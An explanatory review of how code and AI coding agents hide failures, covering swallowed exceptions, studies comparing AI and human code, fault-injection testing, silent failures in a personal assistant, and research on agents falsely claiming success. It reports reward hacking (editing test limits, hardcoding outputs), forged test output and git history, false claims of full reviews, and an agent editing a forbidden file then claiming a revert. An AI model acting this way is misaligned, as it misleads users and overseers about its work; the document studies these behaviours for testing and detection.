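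A default value is most harmful when it could also be a real one, like the credit limit of 0 returned when the database was locked. Such a default can also hide bugs from testers. The forum post *Beware LLMs’ pathological guardrailing* gives the example of a function that returns 0 when its database query fails. If the code misspells the table's name, the query will fail every time, but testers could miss the mistake because the function still returns a number.

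In a shell, a developer can discard a script's exit status without meaning to. For example, `python save_limit.py | tee output.txt` saves a copy of the script's output, but Bash by default reports the exit status of `tee`, the last command in the pipeline, instead of the script's. A developer can also discard the status deliberately with `python save_limit.py || true`, which runs `true` whenever the script fails, and `true` always succeeds.

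A warning in a log helps only if somebody reads it. Monitoring programs can hide errors too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a summary that counted only checks marked "fail" and left out those that had crashed.

### Ignored errors before coding agents

People wrote such code long before coding agents existed. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems that store and process data across many machines. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost their data or their normal access to the system. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software explicitly signalled an error and then handled it wrongly, compared with 25% of the less severe failures. In a quarter of the catastrophic failures, the handler ignored the error or only wrote to a log, like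 the one in the credit-limit function.

One such handler caused data loss in HBase, a database that stores each table in regions and splits a region when it grows too large. A split failed after HBase had already removed the old region's entry from its index. The handler only logged "split failed", which left the table without the old region or the new ones meant to replace it. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler retry the split.

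Because Yuan and colleagues started from failures, their figures don't show how often an ignored error is harmless. They found that developers had ordinary reasons for ignoring errors. Some were short of time, and some did not understand why a library had raised an exception. One left a handler empty with the comment "Will never happen", although a number too large for its variable could have caused that error. Yuan and colleagues also found five empty handlers in their own checking program.

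### Legitimate handling

Programs have to catch some errors, so a tester needs a way to tell a sound fallback from one that hides the failure. A useful test is whether the caller can tell the degraded result from a real one using only the function's return value, any exception it raises, and the program's exit status.

Suppose a script cannot read a customer's credit limit because the database is locked. If it waits, retries and succeeds, it can return the limit without reporting the lock. If it reads the morning's export instead and returns 5,000 dollars with the source and time, the caller can decide whether the figure is recent enough. If it returns only the number, the caller will assume it is current. That does no harm if the limit hasn't changed since the export, but the caller cannot know whether it has. Returning `None` reports the failure only if `None` always means that the read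 failed. If it can also mean that the customer has no limit, the caller cannot tell which is true.

Even an empty exception handler can be acceptable. Yuan and colleagues show code that sets a variable to null, tries to fill it, and catches the exception without doing anything. The next line handles the error by checking whether the variable is still null. Errors during shutdown or while deleting temporary files often don't affect the result either, although a file that can't be deleted may point to a more serious disk problem.

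A program can pass the test without stopping, and stopping can be the wrong response. In HDFS, a file system spread over many machines, one handler caught every kind of exception and shut down its machine's process. The developers had intended the shutdown for incompatible software versions. When the central server had a brief fault, the handler took down every storage machine in the cluster.

### AIRA's comparison of AI and human code

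In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) argues that AI systems write failure-hiding code more often than people do. AIRA (AI-Induced Risk Audit) is a set of 15 checks, most of which a scanning program runs. The checks look for code that lacks what Parris calls failure truthfulness, meaning that a system's outputs accurately represent whether it succeeded or failed internally. The credit-limit function lacks this property, even though it gives correct results while the database works.

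Five checks matter most for suppression:

| Check | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| C01 | Code that reports success after a critical operation has failed |
| C02 | Audit records that can disappear without stopping the program |
| C03 | Handlers that swallow exceptions |
| C06 | Return values such as `None` that could mean either "nothing there" or "failed" |
| C14 | Tests that cover failures less well than successes |

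Parris treats the combination of C01 and C03 as a frequent sign of explicit concealment, and the credit-limit function has both faults. His own example, which is almost the same, tries to save some data, logs a warning if that fails, and returns "ok" either way.

For his main comparison, Parris took 955 files from AIDev, a public collection of code changes submitted by coding agents. He drew the human files from 1,636 candidates on GitHub, after filtering out those with signs of AI use, and matched them to the AI files by programming language and size. The scanner reported 415 high-severity findings in the AI-attributed files (0.435 per file) and 231 in the human files (0.242 per file). The AI rate was higher in all three languages.

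| Language | AI-attributed files | Human files | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.682 | 0.367 | 1.86 |
| Python | 0.293 | 0.129 | 2.27 |
| TypeScript | 0.319 | 0.224 | 1.42 |

The difference was largest for exception handling, with 263 failures in the AI-attributed files and 185 in the human ones. A failure here is probably a file with at least one finding rather than a single finding, because one check produced all the low-severity findings but had only about half that many failures. If so, 28% of the AI-attributed files and 19% of the human ones contained suspicious exception handling, a ratio of 1.4. Part of the headline ratio of 1.8 would then come from files with several findings each.

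The AI-attributed files came from 135 repositories and the human ones from 279. Parris set a limit of four files per repository, but the 955 AI files average seven per repository, so the limit cannot have applied to the AI side. Files from one repository tend to share a style of error handling, so a few repositories with careless error handling could raise the AI rate considerably. In an earlier pilot with 300 files on each side, a single human-side file produced 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in TypeScript. Human TypeScript looked worse than AI TypeScript when that file was included, but better when it was excluded.

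Parris did not match the files by purpose either. A program that calls databases and web services needs more handlers than one that does arithmetic, so it has more chances to get one wrong. Counting suspicious handlers as a share of all handlers would have accounted for this.

Some labelling errors probably make the difference look smaller than it is. The scanner can't identify who wrote each line, so it may count old human code as agent code in a file that an agent only edited, and some of the human files may contain undeclared AI code.

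The severity ratings follow fixed rules and don't reflect what a fault would do in practice. In Parris's first study, for example, every C01 finding was rated high and every C06 finding medium. Parris, the sole author, derived the checks from his own hypothesis and wrote the scanner. He does not report how many findings an independent reviewer would confirm. In a side experiment, he had a language model apply the same checks to three files. The model marked as passed 17 of the 22 checks that the scanner had marked as failed. Parris concludes that the model overlooks concealed failures, but some of the scanner's findings may have been false alarms, and nobody can tell without a human verdict on each one.

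The scanner doesn't flag AI code more often on every check. Human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, and several other checks came out nearly even. The comparison is reasonable evidence that these AI-attributed files contained more suspicious handlers, but the size of the difference elsewhere is uncertain.

A larger study, *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), attributes the code more carefully. It ran standard checking tools on the code before and after each of 302,600 commits (saved changes) by AI assistants, and counted a new problem only if it was on a line the commit had changed. It found 484,366 problems, including 41,374 (8.5%) cases of overly broad exception handling. AI assistants evidently write many such handlers, but this count alone doesn't show that people write fewer.

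### Whether training rewards code that doesn't crash

Parris attributes the pattern to training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If human graders mark down a crash more than a wrong answer, the model can learn to return a wrong answer rather than crash. The forum post attributes it to automated grading instead. A program that crashes fails its test, while one that catches the error and returns 0 may pass if the test doesn't check that value. The post gives no data for this explanation.

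Comparing the files can't test either version, because it shows only what the code looks like. Models also learn from human code, and the handlers that Yuan and colleagues found show that it contains many examples to imitate. Users who ask for "robust" code may also get more of these handlers.

Parris proposes giving the same coding tasks to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to a version further trained on human feedback. If the second model's code suppresses more errors, the further training probably contributes. But such training usually changes several things, including the example answers the model learns from. A more direct experiment would train two copies of one model on the same tasks and change only the grading. For one copy, the grading would also include hidden tests that trigger each error and give credit when the program reports it. If the hypothesis is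 right, that copy's code should suppress fewer errors.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that models write code to suit a grader. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training. They trained copies on invented documents in which graders and other authorities, such as users, had opposite preferences about three features of coding style, including defensive coding.

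Across 14 coding evaluations and all three features, later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly on average, while the effect of other authorities' preferences stayed roughly constant. Such a model may well write code to avoid crashes if it believes that its grader penalizes them. But Højmark and colleagues supplied the beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training taught o3 to suppress errors.

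Developers can act without knowing the cause. The forum post recommends telling the agent to let errors reach the caller and never to invent a default value after an error. A reader adds that agents often fail to follow such instructions at first but can correct the code when told to review it. Neither the poster nor the reader measured the effect.

### Scanning the code and forcing the error

Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator, a static checker, which reads code without running it. It warns about error handlers that are empty, only write to a log, contain a note such as "TODO", or shut the system down after catching a broad class of exceptions. It took less than 15 seconds on each of nine systems and found 121 bugs and 379 cases of bad practice, with 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the cases to the developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17.

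Aspirator raised many of its false alarms because it could not follow the program from one function into another, where a later line handled the error. It also recognizes only simple patterns. Fixing what it flagged could have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems studied. In most of the other catastrophic failures, the handler did something wrong rather than nothing.

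A dynamic test runs the code, forces the exception and observes what happens. Yuan and colleagues estimate that running the faulty handler in any test would have exposed another 23% of the catastrophic failures. They recommend starting from a handler and working backwards to a situation that triggers it, since random fault injection may never produce the rare sequence of events it needs.

Ordinary tests seldom run the error handlers that agents write. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral et al., 2026) found that tests never ran 81% of the try-catch lines that agents added in Python and 86% in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. Python test coverage was also low overall, and tests missed 63% of simple assignments. In half of the pull requests that changed a program's code, the agents changed no tests.

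A scanner can list the error handlers, and a dynamic test can then force the error in each. For the credit-limit function, the tester needs a small script that calls it without catching exceptions.

1. Set the stored limit to 5,000 dollars, run the script with a new limit of 8,000, and confirm that the change works when the database is available.
2. Reset the limit to 5,000. Lock the database from a second connection and run the script again. A thin layer around `db.execute` records the exception before passing it on, which proves that the fault fired.
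3. Release the lock and read the stored limit through a new connection.

| What the tester checks | Database available | Locked, function as written | Locked, handler removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller receives | "ok" | "ok" | An exception |
| Exit status | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stored limit | 8,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Result | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The function as written fails because the caller and the exit status both indicate a write that isn't in the database. Without the handler, all three show that the write failed, which is an honest failure. A version that retried until the lock cleared and then stored 8,000 would be a verified recovery. A version that returned an error status would also pass, provided the script turned that status into a nonzero exit code.

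The tester should run the exact command that operators will use, because that command may add `|| true` after a correct script and hide its failure. The tester should also get the exit status from the operating system rather than from the agent's transcript, since an agent can forge terminal output.

Checking the stored state also exposes a fault that involves no exception. If the customer number doesn't exist, the database changes no rows and raises no error, so the function would return "ok" even if its handler were removed. A scanner that looks for bad handlers would miss this fault, but the tester can find it by running the same script with an unknown customer and seeing that no record holds the new limit. To pass, the function has to check that the update changed exactly one row.

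The test itself may be faulty, for example if it never triggers the lock. *OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) accepts a test written by an agent only if it passes on the correct code and fails on several plausible but wrong versions. By the same standard, the locked-database test must fail on the original function and pass on the repaired one. Agents find such tests difficult to write, and the best score in any of the three languages tested was 25%.

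### When the agent can see the tests

An agent that knows how a tester will check its code may pass the check without doing the work. This is called reward hacking. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting it. The researchers gave coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the test cases and the program that ran them, and could read or edit both. The researchers held back up to 30% of the test cases, at most ten per problem.

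| Method | What it caught | What it missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Answers copied from the visible tests | Three partial solutions that passed every test | 4 of 14 alarms, for slow code or a missed special case |
| Language-model judge (GPT-5) | Every known case on clearly stated problems | Two cases on problems with faulty tests | One on clearly stated problems, two on the others |
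| Check for edited test files | One altered test program and five deletions | Anything written into the solution itself | All six solutions were correct |

Some of the partial solutions resemble exception suppression. One program from Anthropic's agent solved small cases properly and printed 0 for all larger ones, because the agent guessed that 0 was usually right. A program like this can pass hidden tests if they come from the same lopsided set as the visible ones.

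The file check found interference, but none that concealed a wrong answer. Google's agent removed the test program's time limit once and deleted the program five times after the tests had passed, apparently to tidy up. Gabor and colleagues count removing the limit as reward hacking and the deletions as other unwanted behaviour.

The judge's good record is based on 12 known cases in 308 solutions. People reviewed the solutions that one of the methods had flagged but only a sample of the rest, so the judge may have missed cases that nobody found. The judge also didn't see the test cases, so it mistook code written to match a faulty test for an honest error. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to do worse on large programs than on short contest problems, and cite another study that found this.

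None of the three methods forces an error, so a tester has to write hidden tests that do. If the visible test locks the database, an agent could write a function that reports the lock error and suppresses all others. A hidden test that fills the disk or revokes write permission would expose the suppression.

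## Errors lost on the way to the operator

An operator may never learn of an error that a program reported correctly, because the report has to pass through other programs first. *When Errors Become Narratives* traces such losses in a personal assistant that the paper's author, Wu, runs with help from Anthropic's Claude.

The assistant has run continuously since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs gather papers and notes, process them with language models from eight providers, and send the results to the user. Wu tests it with 4,286 unit tests of small pieces of code and 827 governance checks of system-wide rules, such as the rule that every registered job must be on the schedule.

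Wu calls a failure silent if the system's indicators stayed green while it lasted, or if an alarm gave no cause that anyone could act on. In eight weeks, Wu documented 22 silent failures, which fall into five classes, and wrote up each as a chain of causes from trigger to symptom.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment or platform | Code works on the development machine and fails in production |
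| Wrong design assumptions | A parser finds fields by line number, so one line that the model leaves out shifts all the later fields |
| Swallowed or diluted errors | An exhausted quota reaches the operator as "502" |
| Chained fabrication | A digest describes a crisis that never happened |
| Missed steps and blind diagnostics | A finished job never runs because nobody put it on the schedule |

Missed steps and blind diagnostics account for eight incidents and fabrication for four, which leaves ten for the other three classes if each incident belongs to only one class. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. Ordinary coding mistakes were noticed quickly, while the failures that went unnoticed longest arose between components, where no test ran.

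People reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures. Wu described an early case in *When Your Governance System Starts Auditing Itself*, an April 2026 post. Three scheduled jobs started without their settings and sent their WhatsApp messages to a placeholder phone number. All 692 unit tests passed, and nobody noticed for three days, until a user asked about the missing notifications.

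### An audit that left out crashed checks

Each governance check ends with the status "pass", "fail" or, if the check itself crashes, "error". Simplified, the summary that left out the crashed checks looked like this:

```python
failures = [r for r in results if r.status == "fail"]
if not failures:
    print("all invariants hold")
```

If 90 of 100 checks pass and 10 crash, the list of failures is empty, so the audit reports that every rule holds. A safer summary compares the number of passes with the number of checks that should have run. The number of passes then falls short if any check crashes or never starts.

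Other developers have made the same mistake. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* (2026) describes a program that scans code for passwords before each commit. When a helper program failed, the scanner received an empty list of patterns to search for, and the commit went through. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (2026) describes a program that ran every minute and was supposed to mark shows as live when they began. The production system lacked time-zone data, so the program couldn't work out the starting times. It skipped every show and logged nothing.

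Wu's longest incident lasted 60 days for a similar reason. A backup to an external disk kept failing because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to it. The diagnostic commands ran under the same restriction and returned nothing, which Wu recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log.

### From an exhausted quota to "502"

On two consecutive days, an evening digest failed with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means that one server got a bad response from another. A circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a service after repeated failures, had cut off the main model provider. The digest's requests went to a fallback provider whose free quota the daytime jobs had already used up. The fallback provider reported this in its response, but the explanation was then lost in three steps.

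| Program | What it received | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, which connects to the providers | A response whose body named the quota | A 502 error with the cause inside its body |
| Proxy, which sits between the jobs and the adapter | The 502 error and its body | The short text of the error, because it never read the body |
| Client, which made the request for the digest | The remaining error | "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" |

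Each step is reasonable on its own, but the final message points to the wrong repair. A 502 suggests a temporary network problem, so an operator or agent would probably retry or restart a server, and neither restores a quota. Wu's rule is that every layer must preserve the original cause.

This also affects where a tester should inject the fault. If the injector returns a 502 directly to the agent, the test skips all three steps. To detect the loss, the tester has to return the quota error at the provider's end and check whether the word "quota" reaches the operator.

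The harness can even replace an error with an answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports this in Who&When, a public collection of failed multi-agent runs. In 45% of the failures from hand-built systems, a model provider's content filter crashed the run, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone who grades only the answer would wrongly attribute the failure to an agent.

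### Checks that ran no code

Wu stores the code of many checks in a configuration file, and an executor reads it from there and runs it. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name from the one the executor read. The executor found nothing, so it ran an empty program:

```python
code = check.get("code", "")   # empty if the field has another name
exec(code)                     # runs nothing, so nothing can go wrong
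status = "pass"
```

Counting passes would not have helped, because all 67 checks passed. Wu writes that this went on for months, but at least 31 of the checks can't have been empty for more than about two months before the study appeared in June, because the audit had only 36 checks when Wu described it in April.

Tests that run real code can also check the wrong thing. In another incident, 12 tests passed on sample text with a kind of heading that the production system never produces, while that system was sending users three messages instead of four.

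### How a lost error becomes a story

One nightly job asks a language model to extract signals from about 290 notes and then asks it to find connections among them. One night it sent the user an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The crisis did not exist. Wu traced the report back to one malformed character:

1. A note contained a character that the program could not encode, so the program sent the adapter an incomplete request.
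2. The adapter rejected the request with error 400, "Bad JSON".
3. The extraction step printed this error to its standard output, the channel through which it also returned its results.
4. The next step saved everything from that channel as signals from the notes.
5. The model received a list of error messages, looked for a common theme and wrote about trouble at a platform.

The model's input didn't distinguish the error messages from data, so the model was not concealing a failure. Most of the fabrication in the September benchmark, *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), also followed failures that weren't declared in the model's input. Wu fixed the fault mainly by sending diagnostic messages to the separate error channel with a single redirection (`>&2`). Wu argues for this kind of repair because it permanently stops errors from entering the data, while new malformed characters will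 always turn up.

A model can also invent a repair. In one case, the system had saved an automatic alert in the chat history as if the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the assistant replied that it had received a follow-up task from the alert. It then told the user to give the scheduling program full access to the disk. Nothing in the conversation supported this advice, although Wu learned weeks later that scheduled jobs did lack disk access, which had caused the 60-day backup failure.

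False accounts can also arise when no error has occurred or when no model wrote the text. Another digest falsely announced a new version of the user's project after the model received a list of relevant papers with no label explaining why they were there. When the model call in a weekly review failed, a fallback script sent out leftover headings as the review and recorded that a model had written it.

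Wu also changed the prompts to forbid invented claims, and some of the new instructions quoted false sentences from earlier incidents. In the nightly job, the targeted patterns became 53 to 92% less common. Those patterns are ways of arguing, such as long causal chains and conclusions introduced by "therefore", so the figures don't measure how many false claims remained.

### Sabotage validation

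Wu found the 67 empty checks through sabotage validation. For each new check, the developer breaks what the check guards, confirms that the check fails, and undoes the damage. One new check kept passing after the sabotage, so Wu looked for the reason and found the misnamed field.

The method also exposed checks that passed only because they matched their own text. Suppose a check searches all the project's files for a required line of code. The check's own file contains that line as the search text, so the check passes even after someone deletes the line from the program. Deleting the line and running the check reveals this flaw, which someone reading the check might miss.

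Sabotage shows only that a check catches the violation the developer thought of. Wu later ran 16 destructive scenarios against the whole system, ten replaying known incidents and six probing suspected blind spots. The guards caught all 16 only after Wu added more guards in response to the first results.

A fault-injection suite needs the same treatment, because its graders can fail silently too. Kraishan's self-test showed that the injector worked, but a working injector doesn't help if the grader reads an empty field and passes every run. Nothing would look wrong, since the clean runs would pass as well. The tester can expose such a grader by giving it made-up run records with known verdicts. For the locked customer database, where the true credit limit is 5,000 dollars and the agent may use the morning's export, they could look like this:

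| Made-up run | Correct verdict | Grader fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports 2,500 dollars | Fabricated | The grader never compares the answer |
| The agent reports 15,000 dollars | Fabricated | The grader only looks for the text "5,000" |
| The agent reports 5,000, but the injector logged no fault | Not a recovery | The grader ignores the injector's log |
| The agent reports that it could not read the limit | Honest failure | The grader treats a missing figure as a pass |
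| The injector's log is unreadable | No verdict | The grader treats "could not check" as "nothing wrong" |
| The fault fired, and the agent opened the export and reported 5,000 | Verified recovery | The grader rejects everything |

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) lists searching for the expected text, as in the second row, among the usual ways of scoring written answers.

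One bad record is enough to show that a grader never runs, but it takes more to show that a grader sometimes misses fabrications. A grader that catches 80% of fabrications has only about a 4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of catching all of 14 independent examples.

Some benchmarks already test their graders this way. For research tasks, *ARE-bench* (2026) gives its language-model judge an empty submission, which should score near zero, and a fabricated one that looks complete, which should score clearly below real attempts. For web tasks, *Back to Basics* (2026) uses a complete recording of a person doing the task, the same recording cut just before the last required step, and an empty recording. Only the complete recording should pass. The cut recording is the hardest of these to grade correctly because almost everything in it is right.

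Made-up cases may still differ from what agents do, so *Back to Basics* also had a person review 120 agent runs. Both of its graders had rejected 30 of the runs, and the reviewer would have passed three of those. Language-model judges need such checks most. Advani found that the best judge scored 0.54 at spotting false successes on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, which is barely better than chance. Wu's own model-based reviewer had a faulty file path and once reported a truncation that hadn't occurred.

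Graders should also leave the environment unchanged. In *Why Your Control Plane Is a Convergence Engine, Not a Policy Engine*, Wu (2026) describes making the audit add missing jobs to the schedule automatically after a finished job had missed two nightly runs. A bug then made the audit create the same duplicate entry three times, and Wu now lets it only observe. In a fault test, a grader that repaired the database before reading it would credit the agent with the repair.

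### What one system can show

Wu's study documents one working system well enough to show that these failures occur and how they come about. Outsiders can examine much of the evidence because Wu published the postmortems, the tests and the audit program, which anyone can install as *openclaw-ontology-engine*.

The incidents come from one system on one operating system, so they cannot show how common such failures are elsewhere. A system that doesn't use models to write digests, for example, might never produce a story like the Hugging Face crisis. Wu and Claude classified the incidents themselves, with no independent reviewer, and Claude also helped write the postmortems and the paper.

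The way Wu collected the incidents also affects the percentages. Wu found that the audit, as it stood beforehand, could not have fully caught any of the 15 incidents examined. A figure near zero was likely from the start, because a fault that the audit catches in time doesn't become a silent incident. Wu makes this point about the unit tests, and it applies to the audit as well. Wu judged that guards added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat in 13 of the 15 cases. The 70% that people noticed may reflect an unusually attentive operator, and failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study are missing from the data.

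Wu cannot calculate what share of errors never reached the operator, because nobody knows how many errors occurred. A fault-injection test can measure this share, since the tester knows how many errors they injected and can count how many reach the operator with their cause still identified.

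## False claims of success and forged evidence from coding agents

In Wu's assistant, errors got lost as they passed through several programs. A coding agent can also see an error itself and still tell the user that the work is done. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,794 coding-agent runs without injected faults. In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success and backed the claim with made-up evidence.

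### How a failed run develops

The tasks come from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of 240 tasks that agents solve by typing commands in an isolated environment. Automatic tests check only the final state of that environment. Zhao and colleagues paired each of seven older models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three harnesses and analysed 89 tasks for all 21 combinations. The agents succeeded in 610 runs and failed in 1,184.

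Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for each run, with evidence for each label. Two people then independently reviewed each failed run, and people decided every final label. The two reviewers' agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.78 to 0.94, depending on the label. Both worked from a machine-written draft, so they might have agreed less often without it.

The annotators marked three points in each failed run:

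| Point | Meaning | Median step | Website example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determines the failure, identified in hindsight | 7 | 2 |
| Lock-in | The step after which the agent never gets back on course | about 12 | 6 |
| First visible sign | The first output that shows a problem | about 16 | 23 |

In the website example, GPT-5 had to build a site inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command that should have moved it into the repository. The command didn't move it and printed nothing, which the agent took as a sign of success. It wrote every page in the wrong folder until step 23, when Git, the program that manages the repository, reported that there was no repository there.

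Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable after lock-in, but they mean only that the agent did not recover. At step 23, the agent could probably still have copied its pages into the right folder.

In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made and recovered from at least one error. A tester who injects a fault should therefore expect other errors in the same run and shouldn't assume that every repair is a response to the injected fault. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts took 12.

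The agent responded to at least one error signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. This probably exaggerates the difference, because Zhao and colleagues counted only responses before lock-in. A successful run has no lock-in, so the agent had the whole run to respond. In many failed runs, the first visible sign came too late for a response to count.

After lock-in, most agents kept working:

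| What the agent mainly did after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 9 |
| Tried to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 21 |
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 2 |
| Repeated the same approach | 15% | 17 |
| Claimed success with made-up evidence | 15% | 8 |

Fabrication occurred in 26% of the failed runs but was the main activity in only 15%, because agents often combined it with other behaviour, such as first trying to repair the wrong problem.

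### Why fabrication begins at lock-in

In 84% of cases, the fabrication began at lock-in or later, and the median starting point was the lock-in step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fabricate in response to a failure they can't repair. An agent that can't finish the task can either report the failure or produce something that looks like a finished result.

The timing doesn't prove that unrecoverable failure leads agents to fabricate, because it follows partly from the definition of lock-in. Suppose an agent could still fix a broken script at step 12, but instead invents a result file and stops. No recovery follows, so the annotators must place lock-in at step 12 or earlier. The fabrication then appears to follow an unrecoverable failure, although the agent ended its chance of recovery by fabricating.

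A fault-injection test could separate the two explanations. The tester would inject the same persistent fault into two versions of a task, one with another legitimate route to the result and one without. In the version without another route, the agent cannot recover once the fault occurs. If agents fabricate because they cannot finish, they should do so much more often in that version. Woo and colleagues' coding agent could not recover either, because the data service refused every request, and it sometimes fabricated a result file.

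Lock-in is hard to detect during a run. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening steps of 600 runs, half of which failed, and had it judge whether each had already locked in. Its positive judgments were right 82% of the time, but it found only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name and 28.8% when also given the requirements. For cases where the agent had ignored a requirement, adding the requirements raised the share found from 3% to 22%. A judge of an agent's work should therefore get the full task description, though even then it will miss most failures in progress.

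### Unsupported claims and forged evidence

An agent that writes "all 12 tests pass" without running the tests has made an unsupported claim. If it also writes fake test output, it has forged evidence. Forged output is more dangerous because it gives the user a reason not to check.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) make the same distinction in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues (public problem reports) from the pages of 13 AI models and coding tools. Language models narrowed these down to 789, and three people confirmed 547 of them as safety failures in ordinary use. In 86 of the 547, the agent made an unsupported claim to have done or investigated something, which Al Hasan and Biswas call deception. In 53, it forged evidence such as terminal logs, which they call fabrication. Both labels describe what the agent produced, not its intent.

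In one of the fabrication cases, an agent caused a crash and then invented a history of code changes that put the blame elsewhere. A user can expose this kind of forgery by running `git log`, which prints the real history.

The counts of 86 and 53 can't be used to work out how often agents do this, because nobody knows how many sessions the users of these tools ran. The 86 incidents are 16% of the confirmed safety reports, which doesn't measure the share of sessions that contain a false claim. Users also report only the false claims they notice, and a convincing forged log is easy to miss. A popular tool will get more reports than a rarely used one, even if both fail equally often. One incident can have several labels, so adding 86 and 53 may count some incidents twice.

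An incident from September 2025 shows that a false claim can be hard to classify afterwards. A developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code." The agent changed the configuration file `wrangler.toml` anyway, and the service no longer started. When the developer objected, the agent said it had reverted the file and that `git diff`, a command that lists changes, showed none. According to the developer, the changes were still there.

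Al Hasan and Biswas use the claimed revert as their example of an unsupported claim. The statement about `git diff` is harder to classify. The agent may have invented the result without running the command, or it may have run the command, seen the change and misreported it. It may even have reported the output correctly. If the change had already been staged or committed, plain `git diff` would have printed nothing even though the file still differed from the original.

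The trajectory would show which of these happened. A tester can check the revert itself by comparing the file with the version from before the agent started work.

### Claims to have read unopened files

Unlike incident reports, controlled runs can measure how often agents make false claims. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems or a collection of mathematical proofs for errors. The researchers did not break any tools, and each model could take in all the files at once.

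Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and four openly available models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three tasks. This gave 1,140 runs.

To check the agents' claims, Smyth and colleagues had a program find the lines in each file that occur in no other file. A file counted as opened if at least one of these lines appeared in the output of a tool call, whether by the main agent or by a subagent (a helper agent that the main agent starts). A command that only named the file did not count. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the list of opened files with the agent's final message and saved report. It judged whether the agent claimed a full review, admitted that it had not opened some files, or did not mention them.

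This standard is lenient, because a file counts as opened if the agent reads a single line of it. In 17.8% of the runs where the agent opened every file, it read fewer than half of the lines.

In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. The table shows what it then told the user.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed a full review | Left the gap unmentioned | Admitted the gap |
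|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 48 | 14 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 | 28 | 46 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 44 | 31 | 3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| Four open models | 244 | 150 | 33 | 61 |
| All models | 774 | 409 | 213 | 152 |

Agents explicitly claimed a full review in 52.8% of the incomplete reviews and did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. Smyth and colleagues call both groups, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews in total, misleading because the prompt had asked the agents to report the scope of their review.

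The ranking of the models depends on whether omissions count as misleading. Grok 4.6 seldom claimed a full review, but it usually didn't mention that its review was incomplete. Opus 5 made far more explicit false claims, yet it had the lowest share of misleading reports when omissions were counted, because it admitted that its review was incomplete in all the remaining cases.

The false claims also concealed real defects. Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four in the files for each task. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that did an incomplete review but told the user so missed even more (76.8%).

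In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Agents that had to use them opened every file more often, but their reports were no more honest. When their reviews were incomplete, these agents failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates apply to long, demanding reviews, and rates on short tasks may be much lower. Smyth and colleagues chose large collections of files partly because smaller ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

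### What the developers' system cards say

Developers describe this problem in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false completion claims in its cards for the Claude 5 models and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. This fits the subagent experiment, in which the Claude models misled users in a larger share of incomplete reviews when they had to delegate.

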